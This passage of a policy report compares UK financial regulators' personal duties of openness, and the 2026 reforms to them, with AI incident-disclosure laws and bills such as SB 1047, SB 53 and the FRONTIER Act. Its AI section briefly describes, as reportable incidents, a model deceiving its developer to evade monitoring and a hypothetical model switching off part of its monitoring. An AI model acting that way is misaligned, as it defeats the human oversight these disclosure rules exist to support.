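This route requires the regulator to prove more than the openness rules do. It must prove that the firm broke a rule, and the individuals can dispute this even if the firm has admitted it. Metro Bank had accepted the finding, but Donaldson and Arden gave ten reasons why it had not broken the rule. The regulator must also show that the individual knew the relevant facts, so it could not use this route against an executive who failed to notice the error. Under Rule 3 or Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, carelessness can be enough and the firm need not have broken a rule.

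The duty of responsibility was supposed to help with the problem of knowledge, because the regulator can use it against the senior manager in charge of an area even if they did not know about the firm's breach. Yet according to an article Mondaq published in May 2026, there had been no cases under the duty.

The article does not explain why, but the way the duty works suggests some reasons. The regulator has to prove the firm's breach and then show what a reasonable manager would have done differently, which expert witnesses could dispute at length. A conduct rule charge is simpler if there is evidence that the manager personally did something wrong, and without such evidence the regulator has a weak case. The reversed burden of proof that the Parliamentary Commission wanted would have made cases under the duty easier to bring.

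### Does the duty deter, or is it hard to enforce?

Only a handful of published cases since 2016 are mainly about openness with regulators, in a system that covers tens of thousands of firms. This could be because managers have become more careful or because most failures never come to light, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of cases alone.

The FCA punishes individuals fairly often for other misconduct. The FCA (2026) announced that the Tribunal had upheld bans on two people involved in pension transfer advice, and in September 2026 the FCA decided to ban another adviser and fine him £742,700. So the shortage seems particular to cases about openness, and the practice of charging lies as a lack of integrity partly explains it.

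It is less certain whether the regime has led to more action against individuals overall. According to Mondaq's article, it has not led to a noticeable increase, "at least as far as public perception is concerned", but this is an impression, not a count. Published decisions also leave out investigations that end without a notice. Firms' reports of conduct rule breaches would not fill the gap, since firms mostly report a breach only when they have disciplined the person.

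The argument for deterrence is that senior managers have a lot to lose. Staley gave up £17.8 million after leaving Barclays, and a ban can end a career. A chief executive who has read about his case might well check a letter to the FCA more carefully. But as with the older cases, we cannot tell from published notices how often that happens.

Some people in the published cases had ignored clear warnings. The FCA had told Odey's firm about its concerns before he removed the second committee, and Staley had already paid one fine when he approved the letter about Epstein. Deterrence failed with these people, so their cases are weak evidence of how well it works on everyone else. But the long delays must weaken whatever effect the penalties have. The Tribunal ruled on Banque Havilland more than eight years after its employees devised their plan, and on Odey nearly five years after he first removed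 the committee.

The other explanation is that failures are hard to discover and hard to prove. Proof has been an obstacle in some cases. The regulators lost against Forsyth and had to go to the Court of Appeal over Markou. But they succeeded against Staley, Odey and Rowland, and in each case there was strong evidence that someone had told the regulators something untrue.

Finding out seems to be the bigger difficulty. The FCA learned about Staley's emails from JPMorgan, and the allegations against Forsyth came from a whistleblower. Banque Havilland's plan was in the newspapers before the bank reported it, and Odey made his false claim to the FCA's own staff. In each case, information reached the regulator by a route the person involved did not control. If a manager and their colleagues all keep quiet about a problem that never becomes public, a regulator may never find out.

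This would also explain why the cases involve far more false statements than silences. The regulator can check a false statement against the documents, but silence gives it no reason to ask for them. The most likely explanation for the low number of cases is therefore that silence goes undetected, and that deterrence reduces the number further by an unknown amount. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how often and how early managers volunteered bad news before and after March 2016.

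## What reviews found and what is being changed, 2019 to 2026

The consultations behind the 2026 reforms mainly asked firms what the regime cost them and which parts they could do without, and did not collect that information. We can learn a little from the answers about whether the regime made responsibilities clearer, and almost nothing about whether it made anyone more open with a regulator.

### What firms told the government

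The FCA reviewed the regime at banks in 2019, and the PRA published its own evaluation in December 2020. Both relied heavily on what regulated firms and managers said about themselves. In December 2022 the government announced a wider review. In March 2023 the Treasury issued a call for evidence, and the two regulators published a discussion paper on the regime's effectiveness, scope and proportionality, according to the FCA (2026).

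HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) reports that respondents recognised the role of direct accountability for senior managers, but thought that parts of the regime created unnecessary costs. The regulators received similar responses. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) describes a "widespread appetite to streamline the regime, but without undermining its benefits".

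This praise is some evidence in the regime's favour, because firms pay for the regime and had been invited to criticise it. But they were also writing to their supervisors, and few banks would want to tell a regulator that they dislike accountability.

Between July and October 2025, the Treasury consulted on specific changes to the law. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises the 58 responses. Some came from members of the public, but the 54 respondents it names are mostly banks, insurers, investment firms and their trade associations. Only one of them, the Financial Services Consumer Panel, exists to represent consumers. The summary uses phrases such as "a significant majority" and "a small minority" and gives no counts for any answer.

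The evidence mildly supports the view that responsibilities had become clearer. Most respondents wanted fewer legal requirements for statements of responsibilities, the documents that record what each senior manager answers for. They complained about having to update the statements for minor changes such as temporary cover. Some stressed that the statements still matter for clarity, and some warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far could leave gaps in accountability.

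Respondents were much more critical of certification, the firm's annual check on staff below senior manager level. Firms with many certified staff said they carried out thousands of assessments a year without clear benefit, and several called the certificate a formality. But a small minority argued that certification reinforces a sense of individual accountability below the top level and that standards at smaller firms might slip without it.

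Several firms said that the UK's rules on individual accountability put off candidates from abroad, particularly from the US. This complaint is better evidence than most of the praise that senior people notice the risk of personal liability, because candidates who thought the rules were weak would have little reason to stay away. However, the firms wanted lighter rules, so they may have exaggerated, and fear of personal liability need not make a manager more open with regulators.

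### Openness with regulators was hardly measured

None of the 18 questions the Treasury asked in 2025 was about whether managers tell regulators more, or sooner, than they used to. The only question on the conduct rules was which legal requirements created a disproportionate burden. Some respondents said the rules were important and not burdensome. Many others objected to having to report staff who break them, partly because they did not know what the regulators did with the reports.

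A survey of firms could not show whether the duty has made senior managers more open with the FCA. Managers who have withheld information will not admit it in a consultation response, and those who have been open may have been just as open before 2016.

The regulators have better material in their own files. For each serious problem at a firm, they could record when a senior manager first knew about it, when the regulator first heard, and who told the regulator. If regulators heard sooner after managers knew, and more often from the firm itself, once the regime began, that would be evidence of a change.

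The regime's staggered introduction would help with a comparison, because for nearly four years banks had the new rules while most solo-regulated firms were still under the approved persons regime. The comparison would have to allow for other differences, since large banks were also under unusually close supervision after the financial crisis. It would also test the regime as a whole rather than the personal duty of openness, which senior people in both groups already had. That duty was new only for ordinary staff, who are the least likely to know what a regulator most wants to hear.

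The case that clear responsibilities help rests on opinion, mostly from people the regime regulates. The Treasury's consultations have provided even less support for the claim that a personal duty of openness helps.

### The April 2026 changes

The government and regulators agreed in 2025 to halve the regime's burden on firms. They split the work into two phases because the regulators could change their own rules immediately but needed Parliament to change the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

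The first phase mostly made small adjustments to existing rules. Under the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), most took effect on 24 April 2026, and changes to reporting and processes followed on 10 July. The last changes took effect on 1 September and aligned the regime with new rules on bullying and other non-financial misconduct.

The FCA listed the main benefits for firms when it announced the changes:

- When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, the firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Before, it needed to have the approval by then.
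- Firms need not certify one person several times for overlapping jobs, which cuts the number of certification roles by around 15%.
- Many of the thresholds at which a solo-regulated firm faces the fullest, "Enhanced" requirements rose by 30%, in line with inflation since 2019.
- Firms have more time to report changes in senior managers' responsibilities.

The new guidance on reporting lines is the only part of the package that has much to do with openness. Under it, a senior manager can be at fault if staff do not pass on reportable information. The first phase therefore slightly strengthened the duty to inform regulators while reducing the paperwork around it.

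### The Financial Services and Markets Bill

The government introduced the Bill in May 2026. According to the National Law Review, it removes much of the regime's detail from the 2000 Act and leaves the regulators to decide what to put in their own rules.

The Treasury's reason for this is partly that Parliament wrote detailed requirements into the Act when public confidence in financial regulators was low after the 2008 crisis. The Treasury now thinks several of these requirements add cost without improving governance or conduct, and prevent the regulators from treating small firms differently from large ones.

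In its April response, the government said it would:

- remove the certification regime from the Act;
- let the regulators decide that a firm may simply notify them of some senior appointments;
- repeal the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities;
- repeal firms' legal duties to train staff in the conduct rules and to report disciplinary action for breaking them;
- keep the regulators' power to make conduct rules.

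The last item matters most for openness, because the regulators used that power to write the personal duty. The Bill keeps the power but removes Parliament's requirements for training and for reporting breaches, which supported the duty. If either is to continue, the regulators will have to require it.

The government also dropped its original idea that the Act might force the regulators to designate a large number of senior roles. After taking legal advice with them, it concluded that they could already reduce the number.

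### Who keeps the duty of openness

On 22 October 2026 the FCA (in CP26/37) and the PRA (in CP14/26) published proposals for using the freedom that the Bill would give them. The proposals would abolish certification, require approval for fewer senior roles and relax several reporting requirements.

A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) says that the FCA is not changing its individual and senior manager conduct rules, so the wording of the openness rules would stay the same. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) says that staff who are now certified would remain under the conduct rules. Nearly everyone at a firm would therefore still be bound by Individual Conduct Rule 3, the duty to be open and cooperative. Because certification would end, the FCA suggests renaming the system the "Senior Managers and Conduct Rules regime".

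The FCA would also extend the conduct rules to sole traders. This would add little to their duty of openness, since a sole trader is the firm and already has to be open under Principle 11.

The PRA's conduct rules now cover senior managers, certified staff and some non-executive directors. Without certification, the PRA needs another way to describe the staff it covered. It proposes to keep applying three individual conduct rules to key function holders (people responsible for important functions at insurers), material risk takers (people whose work can significantly affect a firm's risks) and people in certain credit union roles.

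The National Law Review does not name the three rules, but it almost certainly means the PRA's only three individual conduct rules, which require people to act with integrity, to act with due skill, care and diligence, and to be open and cooperative with regulators. If so, the narrower group would keep Rule 3.

| Group | Openness duties now | Under the October proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | The FCA's Rule 3 | No change |
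| Certified staff at banks and insurers | Rule 3 from both regulators | The FCA's Rule 3, and the PRA's only for the roles it lists |
| Senior managers whose firm would notify the regulator instead of seeking approval | Rule 3 and Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 | No change |
| Senior managers whose type of role would be abolished | Rule 3 and Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 | Rule 3 only, unless they are directors or hold another senior role |

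The manager who ran the liquidity reporting team in the earlier example would still have to answer the PRA honestly under the FCA's rule. If the manager were not a material risk taker, though, only the FCA could bring a case for breaking it.

The FCA's rules currently apply to certified staff who take material risks for UK firms, wherever they work. The FCA will therefore need new wording for that group if it wants to keep the same people under the rules, including those abroad.

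### Fewer people with a duty to volunteer

The biggest change to the duty is in the last row of the table. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 applies to people because of the post they hold. If a role stops being a senior manager role, its holder no longer has the duty to volunteer information, even though the rule is unchanged.

The FCA would abolish two such roles. "Other Overall Responsibility" is for executives who run an area that no other senior role covers, and "Local Responsibility" is a similar role at UK branches of foreign firms. The regulators think firms have used these roles as catch-alls and have ended up with too many senior managers, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). Firms would have to give the responsibilities of both roles to other senior managers.

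Suppose an insurer's head of complaints now holds the first of these roles, and complaints are rising because salespeople have been misdescribing a policy. Today the head of complaints must make sure the FCA hears about this, unless a colleague is reliably dealing with it. Under the proposals, the head of complaints would only have to tell the firm promptly and answer honestly if the FCA asked. A more senior person, perhaps the chief operating officer, would have the duty to volunteer the news, but would hear about it second-hand.

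The FCA also plans to make it easier for senior managers to delegate and to rely on layers of management, and to give clearer guidance on how far they can trust the work of the people below them. This is sensible for managers who run very large areas, but it also gives a somewhat better defence to a manager who failed to hear bad news.

One argument for the proposals is that, with one person clearly in charge of an area, nobody can claim to have assumed that a colleague had called the regulator. On balance the proposals are still probably a small loss, because the person who would no longer have the duty is often the one who sees the problem first.

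The FCA would narrow another role at solo-regulated firms, the one covering people elsewhere in a corporate group who influence the firm. The role would cover only those who have significant influence and hold one of several top group jobs, such as chief executive or head of finance. Group decisions can matter a great deal for openness, as Prudential's bid for AIA showed, but a group chief executive in Tidjane Thiam's position would still be covered. The PRA would keep other influential people in the group as senior managers, with firms notifying it of their appointment, so those at PRA-regulated firms would still have a duty to volunteer information.

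### From approval to notification

For some senior roles, a firm would no longer need the regulator's approval in advance. It would do the checks itself and notify the regulator of the appointment up to three months before the person starts. The notification would take effect once the regulator had acknowledged it, or on the start date if that was later.

Both regulators would move the head of internal audit, the senior independent director and the chairs of the risk, audit and remuneration committees to this system. The FCA would add the chairs of the nomination and with-profits committees. The PRA would add several others, including chief actuaries and heads of key business areas. The FCA's change would apply only at Enhanced firms and firms that both regulators supervise. Chief executives, chairs and heads of finance, risk and operations would still need approval.

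Notified senior managers would have the same duties as approved ones and would still appear on the public register. However, the regulator would not have the chance to refuse a candidate before they start, and A&O Shearman reports that the FCA would ask firms for less information about each candidate.

The choice of roles is slightly awkward for openness. The head of internal audit looks for problems that the rest of the firm has missed or hidden, and the chair of the audit committee receives the findings. Both are unusually likely to know something a regulator would want to hear, so leaders who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a particular reason to fill these roles with people who would not make trouble.

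However, approval is a weak protection against that. Thiam, Achilles Macris and Jes Staley all held approved roles when they left regulators with a false or incomplete picture. Approval may work better than those cases suggest, because we cannot see whom the regulators turned down or who withdrew when asked difficult questions. But regulators mostly learn about a person's past from an application, and openness depends a lot on what happens when the firm wants to keep bad news quiet.

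The regulators could still demand approval for a notified role in exceptional cases. According to Travers Smith, the FCA's examples include serious concerns about a firm's governance and a role particularly important to the firm's safety and soundness.

### What regulators would hear about breaches

For staff below senior manager level, firms would have to tell the FCA about discipline for breaking a conduct rule only if it was a final written warning or dismissal, and no longer about every formal warning, suspension or pay cut. They would have up to 14 months to report, and would report only the outcome after any appeal. The requirements for senior managers would stay the same.

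The PRA would also raise its threshold for written warnings but would still want to hear about suspensions, dismissals and pay cuts within seven business days.

The two thresholds would sometimes produce odd results. Suppose a bank trader withholds an email that the FCA has asked for, and the bank gives the trader a first written warning and takes away half of that year's bonus. Under the current rules, the bank would include this in its annual report to the FCA. Under the proposals, the bank would not have to tell the FCA, but it would have to tell the PRA if the trader was a material risk taker, because of the lost bonus.

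The FCA might well hear about it anyway. The National Law Review points out that the higher threshold would not affect a firm's wider duties to notify, including Principle 11. A bank that discovered it had given the FCA an incomplete answer would have to correct it, and would probably explain what had happened.

The greater loss may be to research. Firms' reports are one of the few sources regulators could use to count breaches of Rule 3 by ordinary staff. If the threshold rises, the number of reports will fall in 2027 or 2028 even if behaviour has not changed, and the later figures will not be comparable with the earlier ones.

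Two other changes affect staff who are not senior managers. One concerns training. Travers Smith and the first National Law Review article both say the FCA would replace the current legal duty with a duty to tell staff which conduct rules apply to them and what happens if they break them. A&O Shearman describes a stronger duty, under which firms must still ensure that people understand the rules. If the first reading is right, an email could be enough to meet the duty. The rules are short and easy to read, but without training an employee may not realise that "open and cooperative" covers passing on information through the firm's own procedures.

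The other change is to references. A firm hiring someone into a certified job must currently get a special reference from previous employers, covering disciplinary findings and concerns about the person's fitness. The regulators would keep this requirement for senior managers and drop it for previously certified staff. A trader sacked for misleading a regulator could then find it easier to get a similar job elsewhere, although the firm that sacked them would still have to report the dismissal, and the new employer would still have to check their honesty.

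### The argument over the reforms

The reformers' main argument is about cost. The certification regime covers about 139,000 people performing around 261,000 functions, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The FCA estimates that firms spend £434.5 million a year complying with the SM&CR as a whole, and that the proposals would cut this by about 53%. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) puts the saving at £229.9 million a year. Of that, £133 million would come from ending certification, a little over £950 for each certified person.

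If the certificate is a formality, its cost is high for what it does. The regulators also say that removing it would reduce protection only slightly. Firms would still have to employ honest and competent people and check them on appointment and whenever there was a reason to, rather than every year. The PRA would require banks and insurers to take reasonable steps to ensure that formerly certified jobs go only to people of good repute and integrity.

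Ministers also cite growth as a reason for change, and the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the October proposals as supporting it. The PRA expects around 43% fewer applications for approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). At Enhanced firms regulated only by the FCA, about 15% of applications would become notifications.

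Delays to appointments are now a weaker reason for ending approval, because the regulators have already become faster. According to quarterly figures the FCA published in April, it decided 94.7% of applications within two months and the PRA decided 98%. The government wants to cut the legal limit from three months to two.

Critics mostly worry about who will get senior jobs. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that notification could let unsuitable people into senior roles. In 2025, a minority of respondents had told the Treasury they feared that a firm might appoint the wrong person under pressure from its group's headquarters, and that regulators would be less aware of who was joining and leaving. The National Law Review reports that the regulators recognise that lighter requirements may increase risk in some areas, and it considers the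 effect on oversight uncertain.

The two sides disagree partly about who should have to prove their case. Katten describes the regulators as removing requirements where the evidence does not show that the benefits outweigh the costs. Firms can count the hours they spend on certificates, but it is hard to count the misconduct that annual checks prevented or the times that training led someone to give a regulator bad news sooner. Under that test, regulators will usually remove a requirement that is expensive and hard to evaluate, whether or not it works.

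The openness rules pass the test because telling the truth to a regulator adds almost nothing to a firm's administrative costs. Firms do spend money on training people in the rules, keeping records and reporting breaches. This is a good reason to keep the rules while cutting the paperwork, but it isn't evidence that the rules work, and the reforms would reduce training and reporting that might have helped them work.

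Nearly all the important openness cases have been against senior managers, and the proposals barely affect those at the very top. Staley would have faced the same three charges under the new system. The changes matter more lower down, where problems usually first appear, although very few cases have been brought there that the changes would have ruled out.

### The timetable

Firms must follow the existing rules until the new ones take effect, and much of the second phase depends on Parliament passing the Bill.

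| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Government announces a review of the regime |
| March 2023 | Treasury's call for evidence and the regulators' discussion paper |
| July 2025 | Treasury, FCA and PRA consult on changes |
| 22 April 2026 | Treasury publishes its response; regulators publish first-phase rules |
| 24 April to 1 September 2026 | First-phase changes take effect |
| May 2026 | Government introduces the Financial Services and Markets Bill |
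| 22 October 2026 | Regulators publish second-phase proposals |
| 22 January 2027 | Consultations close |
| By 30 June 2027 | Regulators aim to publish final rules |
| Second half of 2027 | Second-phase changes take effect, if the Bill has become law |

The FCA has asked which features of certification, references and the public directory of certified staff it should keep if it does not abolish them, though Travers Smith thinks it unlikely that any will be kept. Both regulators also intend to review, two years after the changes take effect, whether heads of operations should still need approval.

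## Who must tell governments what in AI law and proposals, 2024 to 2026

AI law has so far put disclosure duties on companies. The EU has required frontier developers to report dangerous incidents since August 2025, California has done so since January 2026, and New York is about to do the same. These laws do not make a named executive answer to the government for the company's openness. The nearest attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required a senior executive to certify the company's compliance every year.

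### The certificate in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train, and a June amendment limited it to those whose computing power would have cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to guard such a model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. They would also have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

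On 8 April 2024, the text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a yearly certificate of compliance signed by the chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer". That clause did not mention perjury. By 5 June the California Legislature had added the words "under penalty of perjury" to it. The certificate had to set out at least:

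- the hazardous capabilities the model had or might reasonably have, and the results of testing for them;
- the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if the company followed it;
- any other relevant information the Division asked for.

The second item would have made an executive put the weaknesses of the company's protocol in writing. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an executive who honestly overrated the protocol would not have committed it. In the UK, by contrast, a senior manager can break the openness rules through carelessness.

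The officer also had to certify compliance with a whole section of the bill, which included the duty to report incidents. If thieves had copied a model in March and the company had told nobody, a chief technology officer who knew this and certified full compliance in December would probably have committed perjury. UK regulators have found it much easier to prove that one person made a false statement than to prove that a company wrongly stayed silent.

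The certificate was still narrower than Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, the UK duty to volunteer information, because it bound only one person, once a year. A head of research who hid a worrying test result from the chief technology officer would not have made any sworn statement.

A developer did not need the yearly certificate if it had decided, with "reasonable assurance", that its model neither had nor would come close to having a hazardous capability. It also had to certify the basis for that decision under penalty of perjury, but the bill did not specify who should sign. A developer that got the decision wrong in good faith counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

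Apart from perjury, the penalties were civil. The Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a developer just over the $100 million threshold risked about $10 million and then $30 million. The bill would also have given employees, including corporate officers, some protection against retaliation if they told the Attorney General about violations.

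In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. A senior officer would still have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, now addressed to the Attorney General, and describe how they had checked compliance. The legislature passed the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. He did not object to the signature requirement, so the veto is poor evidence that he opposed personal certification.

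### SB 53 and honest mistakes

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 places its duties on companies and does not require an officer's certificate. Every company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic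 risks. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

Legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The law defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model. A company is legally a person, and running that company does not make its chief executive a frontier developer.

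A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. Neither ban covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement has to meet both conditions, so a company that honestly claimed to have tested every model, without checking that it had, could still break the law. This is fairly close to the FCA's standard of fault, but only the company is liable.

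The exception could let a company avoid a penalty in a case like Jes Staley's, where the people who wrote the misleading letter believed it. If an AI company's lawyers wrote a similar letter to California about a model's risks, relying on a chief scientist who had misled them, the company could argue that the statement was honest and reasonable. A court might treat the chief scientist's knowledge as the company's. If it did not, the company could go unpunished, and SB 53 has no penalty for the chief scientist.

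SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the company's response. But SB 53 does not require a safety researcher who notices a danger to report it, whereas Individual Conduct Rule 2 would require a UK bank employee with comparable information to tell the firm.

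### Other states and the EU

New York's RAISE Act also binds developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York put the office that will oversee developers inside its Department of Financial Services, but the Act has no equivalent of the UK's personal duties.

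According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, three states have passed laws requiring safety frameworks. The third is presumably Illinois, with SB 315.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on "providers" of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health.

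Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also promise to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. This resembles the UK's statements of responsibilities, except that the people named have no personal duties to the AI Office. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include giving it misleading information in response to a request.

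### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would go further than the state laws. The proposal began as a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July 2026 they and four colleagues introduced a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

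The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports, write detailed rules and license outside verifiers. Larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional duties.

| Developer | Threshold | Main disclosure duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
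| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Public safety framework; yearly outside audit; summary of internal-use risks every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months, and a written response to the government within 30 days |

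#### Incident reports and quarterly summaries

The federal bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's SB 53. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or a loss of control over the model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Under the federal bill, either would count even if nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring would also count if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

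The 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

The FRONTIER Act does not settle when a company has learned something. If an engineer finds that a model has switched off part of its monitoring, and her manager decides that it was a software fault, the company could argue that it had learned nothing until someone senior believed her. UK conduct rules would require the engineer to pass the information on, and the manager could be at fault for blocking it. Under the bill, neither would have a duty, and any penalty would depend on what a court thought the company knew.

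A developer must summarise its assessment of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including any it never releases. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the Under Secretary. Outsiders have the least chance of discovering the risks from internal use. The developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary, so the government would depend heavily on the candour of whoever drafts it.

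#### False statements

The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It prohibits a developer from knowingly giving inaccurate information or a false impression, whereas California's ban can also cover careless statements. Both exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, but the exemption adds little to the bill, which bans only knowing falsehoods.

The ban also applies only to the public report that accompanies a new model. It does not cover the confidential incident reports and quarterly summaries, which nobody outside the government could check. A very large developer could separately face a penalty for a material misrepresentation or omission in its response to a verifier's assessment.

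A developer that breaks the reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Reporting an incident 30 days late could therefore cost up to $30 million, or about 0.6% of three years' revenue for the smallest developer in the top tier.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act binds in person

The FRONTIER Act does not require any officer of a developer to sign a report or tell the government anything. The bill mentions individuals in several places, but most of them work for someone other than the developer or have no duty to disclose.

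Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it is following its framework, and the lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. For very large developers, a partner or equivalent official at the licensed verifier must certify that the assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. This is the closest thing in the bill to the SB 1047 certificate, except that the signer does not work for the developer.

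A verifier can vouch only for what it has seen. The developer must give it records and let it speak to staff on request, and faces the $1 million daily penalty for refusing. But the verifier, like a UK regulator, has to know what to ask for, and the bill does not require anyone at the developer to volunteer a problem to it.

The bill does not set a specific penalty for the person who signs a false certificate. The verifying organisation could lose its licence, but it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

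The bill requires each large developer to give the government the names of three contacts to receive enquiries. The auditor must assess how the developer has chosen and empowered the senior staff responsible for its framework. The government could therefore learn who those staff are, and a later regulator might build on that to introduce personal duties, but the bill gives those staff no duty to the government.

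The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated such an order, or wilfully directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A chief executive could therefore go to prison for secretly keeping a suspended model running, but the bill sets no personal penalty for hiding the incident that would have led the Secretary to suspend it.

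General criminal law covers part of this gap. Under section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, it is a crime for anyone to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government. An executive who wrote a false incident report could be prosecuted under it, as a UK executive could under section 398 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. Section 1001 also covers concealment, but US courts have generally required the defendant to have had a legal duty to disclose. The FRONTIER Act gives that duty to the company, so it would be harder to convict an executive who said nothing.

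#### Employees and state laws

The bill has no section protecting whistleblowers. Members of the public may report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, and employees presumably could too, but the bill itself would not stop the company from sacking them for doing so.

The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. In a statement published by the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, presented the bill as an alternative to differing state rules. A revived SB 1047 certificate would almost certainly fall within the ban, because SB 1047 put the duty to submit it on the developer.

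The bill does not clearly settle whether its ban would cover a state law that bound only executives. It defines a developer as an entity and refers to disclosure "by a developer", so a state could argue that a chief executive's own duty falls outside the ban. The company would reply that a chief executive who discloses its risks does so on its behalf.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced. In early September it was still pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

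### A named officer without a personal penalty

The ARI plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. ARI intends this to provide "direct accountability", but the plan does not set out what would happen to the officer if the framework failed or the company misled the regulator.

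This would give the US something like the UK's statements of responsibilities, though for only one officer. A regulator would know whom to contact and whom to blame publicly. But the officer would have no duty to contact the regulator, and might know less about a problem than the researchers who found it.

ARI's plan would set stricter reporting rules for the use of AI to do AI research. Developers would file a confidential quarterly report with auditable figures, including the share of their computing power used for autonomous AI work. They would also have to report how much of that work people check, and whether the checking meets a set test of meaningful human oversight. If automation changed materially between reports, they would have to report the change within four business days. Staff who disclosed violations would have legal protection.

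ARI modelled these filings on the quarterly and urgent reports that public companies send to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer have had to certify each quarterly report, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Under ARI's plan, no executive would have to certify the AI filings.

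The plan aims to protect companies that are candid. It would punish developers for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but not for errors they found and corrected themselves in good faith. Developers could not be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone, though it could still lead to an examination, stricter reporting duties or evidence that the company had broken its own framework.

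ARI would also let states regulate more than the FRONTIER Act would. A company that complied with federal law would not have to meet an equivalent or weaker state requirement, but a state could impose a stricter one, perhaps by requiring an executive's signature.

### The White House accord

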